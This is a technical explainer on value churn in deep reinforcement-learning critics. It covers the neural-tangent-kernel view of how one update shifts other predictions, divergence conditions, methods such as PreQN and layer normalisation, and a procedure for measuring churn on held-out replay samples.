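# Value churn in deep reinforcement-learning critics: how it is measured, how it changes policies, and what limits it

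## What a critic learns and what it means for it to stay stable

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many of its algorithms contain a critic, a learned function that predicts how much reward the agent can expect from its present situation. In deep reinforcement learning the critic is a neural network, and training it on a few examples also changes its predictions for other situations, a side effect called value churn.

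Double DQN is an agent that learns Atari games from the screen. In each update, it draws 32 remembered moments of play from a large store and adjusts the 1.7 million weights of its critic so that the predictions for those 32 fit better. Every other prediction depends on the same weights, so the predictions for the rest of the store change too. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that after a single update, the critic ranks a different action highest in roughly a tenth of the stored states.

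### Rewards, values and targets

At each step the agent observes a state $s$ (such as a game screen or a robot's joint angles), takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a next state $s'$. Together these four form a transition. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi$, and aims for a high return, which is the discounted sum of all later rewards. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

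Critics come in two forms. An action-value critic estimates

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big),$$

the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. A state-value critic estimates $V^{\pi}(s)$, which leaves the first action to the policy as well. An agent with a $Q$ can act on it directly by taking the greedy action, the one with the highest predicted value, and a policy that always does so is the greedy policy. There is a catch, which Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build into their definitions: greedy play is optimal when the values are already those of the optimal policy. An agent in the middle of training does not have those values.

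The agent could learn values by playing on to the end of each game and fitting the critic to the returns it actually collected, which go by the name of Monte-Carlo returns. Most deep agents bootstrap instead. They take one observed reward and fill in the remainder with a prediction. In Q-learning, the method behind DQN, the bootstrapped target for a transition is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta^-}(s', a'),$$

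or simply $y = r$ if the episode ends there. Here $\theta$ stands for the critic's weights and $\theta^-$ for the weights of the network that supplies the next-state prediction. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the target minus the current prediction, $\delta = y - Q_\theta(s,a)$, and training reduces its mean square over a batch $B$ of transitions:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{(s,a,r,s') \in B} \big(y - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2.$$

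Each update differentiates only $Q_\theta(s,a)$ and treats the target $y$ as a constant. Suppose the reward is 1, the highest prediction in the next state is 10, and the current prediction is 9.9. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 10.9 and the TD error is 1.0, so the update raises the prediction.

In the simplest version, $\theta^-$ is $\theta$, so the critic computes its own targets. Deep agents usually compute the bootstrapped targets with a target network, which is a delayed copy of the critic. Polyak averaging moves the target network a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current critic at every update.

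The transitions come from a replay buffer. Most deep-learning methods assume independent samples, but successive frames of a game are very similar, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stored past transitions and drew mini-batches from them at random. Mini-batches have stayed small in this field even as networks have grown, and *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which agents trained on smaller mini-batches scored better on the standard benchmarks.

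Earlier versions of the policy collected much of the data in the buffer, so this data is off-policy and may include states the current policy might never have visited. The mix of data also changes during training. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes two shifts that a bootstrapping agent faces at once. The inputs change because the agent explores new parts of its environment, and the targets change because they contain the agent's own value estimates.

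### Four agents

The deep Q-network (DQN) learns $Q$ for tasks with a few possible actions and mostly takes the greedy one. It trains on replayed transitions and takes its targets from a frozen copy of the critic that is updated at intervals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this copy as a way to keep the regression target fixed between gradient steps.

A robot arm's motors accept any torque within a range. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) points out that searching this range for the greedy action at every time step would be too slow, and introduces DDPG, an actor-critic agent. Such agents train a second network, the actor, to produce the action. In DDPG and its successors, training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's prediction, and the critic's target uses the value of the actor's chosen action instead of the maximum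 value used in Q-learning.

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, an off-policy successor to DDPG with a deterministic actor. TD3 trains two critics, computes the target from the lower of their two predictions, and updates the actor once every two critic updates.

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou et al., 2018) describes soft actor-critic (SAC), which is also off-policy, but its actor samples actions from a distribution and earns a bonus for entropy, or how spread out that distribution is. A coefficient $\alpha$, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus, and the algorithm tunes $\alpha$ during training.

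*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy method. PPO gathers fresh experience with the current policy, makes several passes over it in mini-batches, and clips its objective so that moving an action's probability far from its old value brings no extra gain. Its critic is a $V$, fitted by squared error, which helps estimate whether an action turned out better than the policy's average.

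These designs are still used. Hussing and colleagues build on maximum-entropy agents with two critics, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from PPO with its learned value function to train language models.

### One entry or every prediction

Churn is a product of the network. If the states and actions are few enough, the critic can be a table with one entry for each pair, and Q-learning updates it by

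$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha_{\text{lr}}\,\delta,$$

where $\alpha_{\text{lr}}$ is the learning rate. In the example above, with a learning rate of 0.1, the entry rises from 9.9 to 10.0. Every other entry keeps its value to the last decimal.

For a network the corresponding rule changes the weights:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha_{\text{lr}}\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a).$$

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) note in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* that this update reduces exactly to the table rule when the parameters are the table's entries, because the gradient is then 1 at the visited entry and 0 at all the others. In a network, the gradient spreads over weights that also feed other predictions. How far each of those predictions moves depends on how much its gradient overlaps with the gradient at the trained pair. This overlap is called the neural tangent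 kernel.

A critic needs to generalize across states because an Atari agent constantly meets screens it has never seen before, and a table would have no useful estimates for them. But generalization also changes values at states outside the mini-batch, where the training loss doesn't measure the error. As Fujimoto and colleagues observe, a gradient step reduces error on its mini-batch but guarantees nothing about the size of the errors elsewhere.

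Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, picture the difference with an imaginary network that accepts the changes for the states in the batch and stays as it was for all others. The gap between this network and the real one is the churn. Let $\bar x$ stand for a state and action outside the batch. The value churn there, for one update from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, is the new prediction minus the old one:

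$$c_Q(\bar x) = Q_{\theta'}(\bar x) - Q_{\theta}(\bar x).$$

The definition is neutral. A change that brings the prediction closer to the truth counts just as much as one that spoils it.

Out-of-batch drift is value churn accumulated over many updates, measured as the difference between the predictions of two versions of the critic from different points in training. If one update raises a prediction by 0.3 and the next lowers it by 0.3, each update has churn of size 0.3, but the drift across the pair is zero. A critic can therefore have large churn with little drift, or large drift from many small changes in the same direction.

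Policy churn is the corresponding change in behaviour on states outside the batch. For a greedy policy, it is the share of states whose greedy action changes. For an agent with a separate actor, it is the change in the actor's output, which is either an action or a distribution over actions. Tang and Berseth measured value churn in Double DQN, policy churn in PPO, and both in TD3 and SAC, so churn also occurs in agents with a separate actor.

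### Three meanings of "stable"

A critic's objective can "stay stable" in any of three senses, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One is a *fixed evaluation problem*: the reward and the policy under evaluation do not change, so there is a single right answer for the critic to approach. Q-learning comes close to this. Its maximum over next actions aims at the values of the optimal policy, which depend on the environment and the discount factor and not on how the agent currently behaves. The critics of TD3, SAC and PPO estimate values for the policy of the moment, and each actor update changes what the right answer is. SAC adds a further source of movement, since its state value includes the entropy bonus:

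$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big(Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\big).$$

When the algorithm adjusts the temperature $\alpha$, the correct values change even if the actor and the environment's reward do not. The change can be large. If the policy's entropy were 2 at every step and $\gamma$ were 0.99, the entropy bonuses would add 40 to a state's value at a temperature of 0.2, and 20 at 0.1.

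*Slow targets* are a different property. Here the numbers that the critic trains towards change only gradually from one update to the next. This is what target networks are for, and *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* credits them with bringing value learning closer to ordinary supervised learning, at the price of some delay. A slow copy of the critic does not settle the matter by itself, though. In an actor-critic agent the target for a transition is roughly $r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta^-}(s', \pi(s'))$, which contains the policy as well. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates this part by holding the target critics fixed and comparing the target before and after a candidate policy update:

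$$\Delta y = \gamma\big(Q_{\theta^-}(s', \pi_{\text{new}}(s')) - Q_{\theta^-}(s', \pi_{\text{old}}(s'))\big).$$

When an actor update changes the next action, the target moves if the frozen critics value the new action differently from the old one. TD3 damps this by also keeping a delayed copy of the actor. SAC keeps delayed copies of only the critics, so changes to the actor affect its targets immediately.

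The remaining property is *steady predictions*, meaning that the critic's values and its ranking of the actions do not drift on a given set of states. The size of a change in the values does not determine whether the ranking changes. Suppose a critic assigns 5.0 to one action and 4.9 to another. If both values rise by 2, the greedy action stays the same, but it changes if only the lower value rises by 0.2.

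(Authors also call an algorithm stable when separate training runs end up alike. Haarnoja and colleagues use the word for SAC in this way, on the strength of similar scores across random seeds, and Hussing and colleagues give a formal measure of how far policies from independent runs differ. That is a comparison between critics or policies with separate histories. Churn and drift concern a single critic and its own past.)

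A critic's predictions can keep changing even when its evaluation problem is fixed and its targets do not depend on its own estimates, at least when the individual labels are noisy and the approximator is a deep network. Schaul and colleagues trained Double DQN normally for 50 million frames on five games, then fixed the policy that generated the data and trained the network towards Monte-Carlo returns instead of bootstrapped targets. This made the task in effect regression on noisy labels, yet the greedy action kept changing at a similar rate.

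Fujimoto and colleagues tested how the speed of target updates affects a critic when the policy is fixed and when it is learning. They tracked the predicted value of a randomly chosen state in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the target update rate $\tau$ set to 1 (in effect no target network), 0.1 and 0.01. With a fixed policy, all three settings converged similarly, though predictions were more volatile at $\tau = 1$. When the policy was also learning from the critic, fast-moving targets made the predicted values diverge wildly. This suggests that slow targets are unnecessary for evaluating a fixed policy but matter a good deal when the policy is changing. The test covers only one environment, and they offer it more as intuition than as proof.

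None of the three properties makes a critic correct, even in a table with no neural network. Achiam and colleagues consider a table in which some state-action pairs never appear in the data. Those entries keep their initial values, and bootstrapping carries their errors to other entries. Suppose an untried action starts at 50 when its true value is 0. If 50 is the highest entry in its state and the discount factor is 0.99, any zero-reward transition into that state gets a target of 49.5. The table can settle, with a fixed problem, fixed targets and no drift, and still be badly wrong.

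Networks with slow targets make similar errors. Fujimoto and colleagues averaged DDPG's predictions over 10,000 states as it learned Hopper and its two-legged counterpart, Walker2d, and compared them with the discounted returns of 1,000 episodes played by the current policy. The critic clearly overestimated in both tasks. Measuring this overestimation required the returns from those episodes, since comparing one version of the critic with the next would not have revealed its size. *HypEMBER* (2026), which presents a method for controlling dynamical systems, notes in its account of DDPG that such errors can pass into the policy because the actor follows the critic's gradient.

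## Calculating how one update changes other states' values

A short calculation gives the value churn at an untrained pair in advance. Let $x$ be the state-action pair that the agent trains on, $\delta$ its TD error, and $\bar x$ any other pair. The update moves the weights by $\alpha_{\text{lr}}\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(x)$. If the step is small, the prediction at $\bar x$ changes by roughly the product of its own gradient with that movement, which is the first term of a Taylor expansion:

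$$c_Q(\bar x) \approx \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(\bar x)^\top(\theta'-\theta) = \alpha_{\text{lr}}\, k_\theta(\bar x, x)\,\delta, \qquad k_\theta(\bar x, x) = \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(\bar x)^\top \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(x).$$

To first order, churn is the product of the learning rate, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and the TD error. The omitted terms are on the order of the squared weight step. For a mini-batch, the churn at $\bar x$ is the average of this product over the batch.

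The update moves the value at $\bar x$ in the same direction as the value at $x$ if the kernel is positive, and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The formula assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser in most deep agents, rescales each weight's step and mixes in gradients from earlier batches, so with Adam the formula is only a guide.

### The whole table at once

If there are finitely many states and actions, the predictions for all of them form one long vector $Q$. Achiam and colleagues show that an average update changes this vector by

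$$Q' \approx Q + \alpha_{\text{lr}}\, K D\,(\mathcal{T}Q - Q).$$

$\mathcal{T}Q$ is the vector of expected bootstrapped targets, so $\mathcal{T}Q - Q$ is the vector of expected TD errors. $D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are each state-action pair's share $\rho$ of the replay data. A pair that never appears in the buffer has a zero entry, so its error contributes nothing to the update, although training on other pairs can still change its value. $K$ contains the kernel for every two pairs. Its diagonal entries determine how strongly a pair's value responds to its own error, and its off-diagonal entries determine how much that error changes the values of other pairs. If the critic is linear in its weights, the formula is exact and $K$ never changes.

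The three factors correspond to the three parts of the "deadly triad": function approximation ($K$), off-policy data ($D$) and bootstrapping ($\mathcal{T}$). Sutton and Barto use this name because the combination can make value learning diverge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that DQN has all three and often learns well anyway. Having all three therefore predicts little about whether learning will diverge, and the sizes of the factors matter more.

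Achiam and colleagues ask when the update is a contraction. A contraction brings any two value tables closer together by at least a fixed factor, where the distance between two tables is their largest disagreement at any single pair. Repeating a contraction leads to the same table from every starting point, and in this case that table holds the optimal values. With $K$ and $D$ both set to the identity matrix, the factor is $1-(1-\gamma)\alpha_{\text{lr}}$, or 0.999 for a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1. Progress is slow but certain. With a general (fixed) $K$ and $D$, two conditions on every pair $i$ are enough:

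$$\alpha_{\text{lr}} K_{ii}\rho_i < 1, \qquad (1+\gamma)\sum_{j\neq i}|K_{ij}|\rho_j < (1-\gamma)K_{ii}\rho_i.$$

(The published theorem has "≤" in the second condition, but equality only guarantees that the distance does not grow.)

The first condition limits the step size. The second strictly limits the cross-effects. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the weighted off-diagonal entries in a row must add up to less than $0.01/1.99$, or about 0.5%, of the weighted diagonal entry. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is about 5%. With 1,000 pairs that appear equally often in the data, the average cross-effect at $\gamma = 0.99$ must be below about five millionths of the diagonal entry, so a critic that met this condition would be almost a lookup table.

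Critics that violate the condition can still converge. The proof takes the absolute value of every cross-effect, which assumes they all push in the worst direction at once, but in practice many cancel or help. It also requires the largest disagreement to shrink after every update, though a method can converge even if that disagreement occasionally grows. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive and doubt that such an analysis can explain why linear TD learning usually works.

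What they take from it is a list of four ways for deep Q-learning to fail:

- The linear approximation breaks. The learning rate is so high that the neglected terms dominate, and the values move in directions that have little to do with their targets.
- The update overshoots. The approximation holds, but the steps are large enough to push predictions past their targets and enlarge the errors.
- The critic over-generalizes, because the off-diagonal entries of $K$ are too large.
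- The critic extrapolates wrongly. Pairs that are rare or missing in the data get their values almost entirely from training on other pairs, and bootstrapping spreads the mistakes.

Errors in bootstrapped targets and in the values of state-action pairs missing from the training data can reinforce each other. Suppose training raises the values of some missing pairs slightly too far. Bootstrapped targets that use those pairs rise too, the critic learns the higher targets, and generalization raises the missing pairs' values again. With weaker generalization, those values would still be wrong but would not keep rising.

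### Two states, one of them untrained

The smallest version of this loop has two states with one action each. State A leads to state B, the agent trains only on A, and no target network holds B's contribution to the target still. The critic is linear, so its gradient at a state is simply that state's feature vector and the kernel is the dot product of two such vectors. Let A have the features (1, 0), with $\alpha_{\text{lr}} = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a TD error of 1 at A. One update raises A by 0.1. The effect on the TD error depends on B:

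| Features of B | Kernel between A and B | Rise at B | TD error after 1 update | TD error after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.9792 | 0.12 |
| (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.12 | 1.0188 | 6.4 |

When B's features are (0, 1), the critic behaves like a table, and the error falls by a tenth. With (0.8, 0.6), the target rises by $0.99 \times 0.08 = 0.0792$ while the prediction rises by 0.1, so the error falls by 0.0208. Repeated updates eventually bring the error to zero, but A has to rise by 4.8 to close an initial gap of 1, and B rises by 3.8 without any observation of what happens there. With (1.2, 0), the target rises more than the prediction, so the error grows by a factor of 1.0188 per update, or about 6.4-fold in 100 updates.

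The runaway case occurs even though the critic can represent the correct values. If all rewards are zero, the correct values are zero, and setting the weights to zero gives them exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a closely related example with two states, whose single features are 1 and 2, and 99% of the training data on the first state. There too, the critic can represent the correct answer, but each update pushes the weight away from it.

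Adding data from B fixes the problem. If B ends the episode with no reward and supplies half of the training data, the critic's overestimate at B produces a negative TD error, which lowers the shared weight more than updates at A raise it. The weight then shrinks by about 6% per update. The errors shrink as long as B supplies more than about 12% of the data. The cross-effect on A is still 120% of the diagonal, whereas the contraction condition would allow at most 0.5% with equal amounts of data from both states.

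### PreQN: removing the cross-effects inside a batch

Achiam and colleagues built an algorithm, Preconditioned Q-Networks (PreQN), to subtract cross-effects before they happen. For each mini-batch it computes the kernel matrix $K_B$ between the pairs in the batch and finds the least-squares solution $Z$ of

$$K_B Z = \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the vector of TD errors. It then takes the usual gradient step with $Z$ in place of $\Delta$. If the system has an exact solution, each prediction in the batch moves, to first order, by the learning rate times its own TD error, as a table entry would.

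If A = (1, 0) and B = (0.8, 0.6) are in the same batch, with TD errors of 1 and 0, the solution is $Z \approx (2.78, -2.22)$. The positive update at A and the negative update at B together raise A's value by 0.1 and leave B's unchanged. Because this calculation neglects higher-order terms, PreQN then shrinks the step until the actual changes in the batch's predictions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the TD errors.

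PreQN reduces cross-effects only among the pairs in the batch, so it does not necessarily reduce churn. If the batch contains only A, $K_B$ is the single number 1, $Z$ equals $\Delta$, and PreQN takes the same step that made the example with B = (1.2, 0) diverge. Adding B to the batch would not fully separate the two predictions, because their feature vectors are parallel and any weight change that moves one prediction also moves the other.

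PreQN nevertheless worked on five simulated robot-control tasks, each run with seven random seeds. It did better than TD3 and SAC on some tasks, including Swimmer and Ant, and worse on others, including Hopper. It used one critic, no target network and no Adam optimizer. Each algorithm was given the activation function that suited it best, which was a sine for PreQN and the standard ReLU, which passes positive inputs and blocks negative ones, for TD3 and SAC. With ReLU, PreQN occasionally diverged. Lowering the learning rate stopped this but reduced performance considerably.

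PreQN also took over 50% longer to run than SAC, because it needs a separate backward pass for every state-action pair in the batch and then has to solve a system of equations. Some of the extra time was avoidable, since the code computed the same gradients twice.

Achiam and colleagues chose sine units based on measurements of the kernel $K$ in freshly initialised networks, using 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three tasks. Off-diagonal entries were larger relative to the diagonal in deeper networks, while width had no clear effect. This ratio was commonly highest in ReLU networks, whereas sine networks combined large diagonal entries with small off-diagonal ones. As expected from these measurements, a sine critic's predictions moved more nearly in the direction of their targets during TD3 training than a ReLU critic's did.

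However, the sine version of TD3 generally scored worse than the ReLU version. This is weak evidence against sine units because the other settings had been tuned for ReLU, but it shows that reducing an update's effect on other states' values doesn't guarantee a better agent. Andrews, Dibek and Palyutina (2020), in *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines*, describe a nearly diagonal kernel as both useful and risky, because in the limit the critic becomes a table and no longer generalizes.

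### How updates spread to nearby states

The kernel gives the size and direction of a change, but determining whether the change helps also requires the TD error at the other state. To first order, training on $x$ lowers the squared error at $y$ when the product $\delta_x\,\delta_y\,k_\theta(x,y)$ is positive and raises it when the product is negative.

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) measured this change in error on three Atari games, with ten runs per game, in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*. After an update on one stored state, they checked the TD loss at states up to 30 steps before and after it in the same trajectory. They first trained networks on fixed targets from an expert agent's data: its returns, its value predictions, or one-step targets that used those predictions. Updates on these targets also reduced the loss at neighbouring states, mostly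 within about ten steps.

When the network instead computed its own bootstrapped targets, as in Q-learning, the benefit to neighbours was more than ten times smaller and faded faster with distance. The benefit was slightly negative with plain gradient descent and with RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales steps without momentum.

Their explanation depends on the signs of the TD errors. In a stretch of play with no rewards and no discounting, predictions of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 give TD errors that are all +1, so an update that raises every state's value helps everywhere. If the predictions are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 instead, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign, and the same update helps half of the states and harms the other half. Among DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, those with both large kernel values and frequent sign changes between neighbouring TD errors performed much worse. Bengio and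 colleagues also found that relying less on bootstrapping, by using TD($\lambda$), made the gradients of neighbouring states more alike. TD($\lambda$) mixes bootstrapped targets with longer stretches of observed reward.

They conclude that Q-learning produces networks that generalize too little and behave rather like lookup tables. That sits awkwardly beside Achiam and colleagues' warning about too much generalization. Part of the conflict comes from what each group measured. A small average benefit to neighbours is compatible with large churn if helpful and harmful changes cancel, and the loss curves alone cannot distinguish this from predictions that barely moved. (Bengio and colleagues also use "interference" for helpful and harmful effects alike, where many others reserve it for harm.)

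Andrews and colleagues tracked the predictions for individual state-action pairs. They used the DQN from the Stable Baselines library on a toy traffic-light problem with two queues of cars, which is small enough to solve exactly. In one state, two cars wait at a red light while the lane with the green light is empty. The correct action is to switch the lights, but the critic gave a higher value to leaving them unchanged. It overestimated the values of the two actions by about 230 and 350, although the correct values differ by only 18. Across the whole problem, the distance to the correct values shrank for about 125,000 iterations and then began to grow, though the values did not diverge.

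They recorded the changes in the value of continuing during 200 updates halfway through training:

| Was the pair in the batch? | TD error (target minus prediction) | Average change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | about +10 | +0.0711 |
| Yes | about −299 | −0.0980 |
| No | none computed | −0.0003 |

Andrews and colleagues report these TD errors with the opposite signs. Their formula subtracts the prediction from the target, but their reported values make sense only if the target is subtracted from the prediction. The errors of size 299 occur when another car joins the waiting queue, which makes the next state worse and should lower the target.

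A TD error 29 times larger produced a change only 1.4 times larger. Andrews and colleagues regard this as the main reason why the values never become correct, and they attribute it to function approximation. Clipping may explain much of this mismatch. Achiam and colleagues mention that DQN implementations commonly limit the influence of large TD errors with the Huber loss, whose gradient stops growing beyond a threshold. If the library does this, the loss has the same gradient at errors of 10 and 299. When the pair was not in the batch, the average change was tiny, but churn was not necessarily small, because increases and decreases cancel in a signed average of noisy changes.

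### Predicting divergence in offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed dataset, so the agent cannot try its actions and find out that they are worse than predicted. The critic's targets therefore often depend on untested actions, which puts the agent in the same situation as the two-state example.

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, extended that example to a whole dataset. Let $X$ be the trained pairs and $X^*$ the next states with their greedy actions. For a very small learning rate and stable greedy actions, the vector of TD errors $u$ evolves as

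$$u_{t+1} = (I + \alpha_{\text{lr}} A)\,u_t, \qquad A = \gamma K(X^*, X) - K(X, X).$$

If $A$ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, some pattern of errors amplifies itself. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. With only one transition, $A$ is a single number. For A = (1, 0) and B = (1.2, 0), it is $0.99 \times 1.2 - 1 = 0.188$, which gives the 1.88% growth per update at a learning rate of 0.1.

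Yue and colleagues trained critics with different discount factors on a standard offline benchmark. SEEM separated the runs well, and critics with a positive SEEM later predicted values above a million. Within a run, SEEM surged at the same time as the predictions inflated.

The theory also predicts when training will collapse. In a two-layer network under plain gradient descent, it predicts that the inverse of the error falls linearly, so the error becomes infinite after a finite number of steps. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 predicted a collapse at step 605, and the network's outputs became invalid numbers at that point. This growth is faster than the exponential growth in the two-state example because the kernel keeps its direction but gets larger as the weights grow. Under Adam, the theory predicts slower growth, with the network's predicted values rising as the cube of time in a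 three-layer network, and the measured curves agreed.

A plain ReLU network is prone to this because of the shape of its kernel. In a small two-input network, Yue and colleagues found that training on one point changed the output at a far corner of the input range about 4.5 times as much as at the point itself. Extreme actions therefore gain value from training on ordinary ones, become the greedy actions, and enter the targets. *DR3* (2021) had reported that gradients at untried next actions come to resemble those at the trained state-action pairs, and proved that enough overlap can keep linear TD learning from converging.

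Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within each layer to a standard mean and spread, gave the network a kernel that peaks at the trained point and fades with distance. It kept SEEM low during training, whereas dropout and weight decay made little difference. Yue and colleagues added it to Diffusion-QL, an existing offline method, on six maze tasks, and the average score at the end of training rose from 29.6 to 80.8. The average of the best scores reached during training rose less, from 75.4 to 87.4, so much of the gain came from runs that no longer collapsed after a good start. Adding the regulariser from *DR3* to Diffusion-QL did not noticeably improve stability or scores.

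The theory behind the forecasts leaves out target networks and any constraint that keeps the policy close to the data. It also assumes that the greedy actions and the kernel's direction eventually settle, which Yue and colleagues observed in their experiments but could not explain. They do not extend the analysis to online agents, because fresh transitions keep changing the kernel.

### How long a kernel stays valid

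Training changes the gradients as well as the predictions, so a kernel calculated at one moment describes the updates around that moment. The classic exception is a network with infinitely wide hidden layers, whose kernel remains constant throughout training. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, prove that this survives two features of deep Q-learning, namely mini-batches that keep changing and bootstrapped targets that stay frozen between refreshes. They obtain a closed formula for the critic at any time. If training continues on a single batch until its TD errors $\Delta$ vanish, the total change elsewhere is

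$$Q_{\text{after}}(\bar x) - Q_{\text{before}}(\bar x) = K(\bar x, B)\,K(B,B)^{-1}\Delta.$$

If states A and B have feature vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), training on A until its value matches a frozen target raises A's value by 1 and B's by 0.8.

St-Arnaud and colleagues tested the formula by using it as the critic in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door. The training loss jumped whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell back to almost zero. This shows that a fixed kernel can learn from shifting data, but the test did not measure how closely an ordinary network follows the formula.

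Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris (2026), in *From Ticks to Flows*, analyse a wide actor and critic by replacing both with linear approximations around their initial weights. They acknowledge that this confines the theory to the "lazy regime", where features do not change and learning is slower than in realistic settings. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the word "lazy". Earlier analyses looked at single hidden neurons, each of which barely moves in a very wide network, but the hidden layers as a whole do change, even when the kernel stays constant.

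Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence about critics of finite width in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*. They study a ReLU critic with one hidden layer in a family of environments constructed so that the targets depend on quadratic combinations of the $d$ observed numbers. They prove that a single informative TD update shifts the hidden weights towards the quadratic pattern. This full update's response to the pattern is $2(d+1)$ times larger than that of an update that trains only the output layer, or 22 times larger for ten observed numbers.

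That factor is evidence against a common shortcut, which is to calculate the overlap between two states from their last-layer features alone. It is not the error of the kernel formula, because the NTK includes the gradients of the hidden weights and so covers the full update. A fixed kernel becomes less accurate at the next update, because the first one has moved the hidden weights and changed the gradients. How much this matters depends on the network's width and the number of updates. In Li and colleagues' bound for a longer run of training, the error from finite width shrinks as the network gets wider but accumulates with every update.

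A freshly calculated kernel reliably predicts the effect of a single small gradient step, whatever the network's width. Predicting the effect of many steps requires the kernel's direction to stay stable, as it did in Yue and colleagues' offline runs with networks of ordinary size. This stability is not guaranteed for an online agent, because its data keep changing. Over a long series of tasks, the agent's kernel can also lose rank, which leaves it with fewer independent ways to adjust its predictions.

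## Measuring churn on a fixed set of replay samples

The kernel formula becomes unreliable over thousands of Adam updates on changing data, and measuring churn directly is simpler. The measurement is the difference between the values that two versions of the critic give the same stored replay samples, and it requires no gradients.

### The procedure

1. Wait until the replay buffer holds some variety, then draw a reference set of perhaps 2,000 transitions. Store a full copy of each one (state, action, reward, next state, and whether the episode ended), because a full buffer overwrites its oldest entries.
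2. Bar these transitions from all later training batches. If the agent uses a churn penalty, which trains on a second batch, bar them from that one too.
3. Save earlier critics. To log at update 10,000 with lags of 1, 10, 50 and 1,000 updates, save the critic at updates 9,999, 9,990, 9,950 and 9,000.
4. Evaluate the current critic and the saved ones on the whole reference set, and subtract the old predictions from the new.
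5. Repeat at a fixed interval, such as every 1,000 updates, and log each lag separately.

With a fixed set, the third step requires saving only the old predictions, not the weights. For 2,000 states with 18 actions each, that is 36,000 numbers, compared with 1.7 million weights in Double DQN. Schaul and colleagues didn't need to save even the predictions, because they used Double DQN's target network as the old critic. Their target network is an exact copy of the critic, refreshed every 7,500 updates, so one update after a refresh, the two networks are consecutive versions of the critic. This doesn't work with Polyak averaging, because an averaged target network generally matches no past critic.

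Excluding the reference samples from training matters more when the buffer is small or churn is measured over many updates. The TD3 and SAC agents that Tang and Berseth studied train on batches of 256 from a buffer of up to a million transitions. Once the buffer is full, 50 updates use about 1.3% of its contents and 1,000 updates use about 23%. Near the start, when the buffer holds 6,000 transitions, 50 updates use 88%, so most of a reference set left in the buffer would have been trained on. Excluded transitions still have near-duplicates just before and after them in the same episode, so holding out whole episodes is safer.

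### From many changes to one number

For reference sample $i$, let

$$c_i = Q_{\theta_t}(s_i,a_i) - Q_{\theta_{t-k}}(s_i,a_i)$$

be the change in its prediction over a lag of $k$ updates. Suppose a reference set has four samples, with changes of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2.

| Measure | Definition | Result for the four samples |
|---|---|---|
| Signed churn | mean of $c_i$ | 0 |
| Absolute churn | mean of $\lvert c_i\rvert$ | 0.2 |
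| Squared churn | mean of $c_i^2$ | 0.045 (root mean square 0.21) |
| Churn of the greedy value | mean of $\max_a Q_{\theta_t}(s_i,a)-\max_a Q_{\theta_{t-k}}(s_i,a)$ | needs the values of all actions |
| Greedy-action change | share of states with a different greedy action | needs the values of all actions |

Signed churn is zero here, just as it would be if no values had changed, so it can't measure how much they move. It shows only whether the critic's values are rising or falling overall. Absolute churn and the root mean square both measure the size of the changes, but the root mean square gives more weight to large ones. If one sample had moved by 0.8 and the other three hadn't moved, absolute churn would again be 0.2, but the root mean square would be 0.4. A wide gap between the two therefore suggests that a few samples changed much more than the rest.

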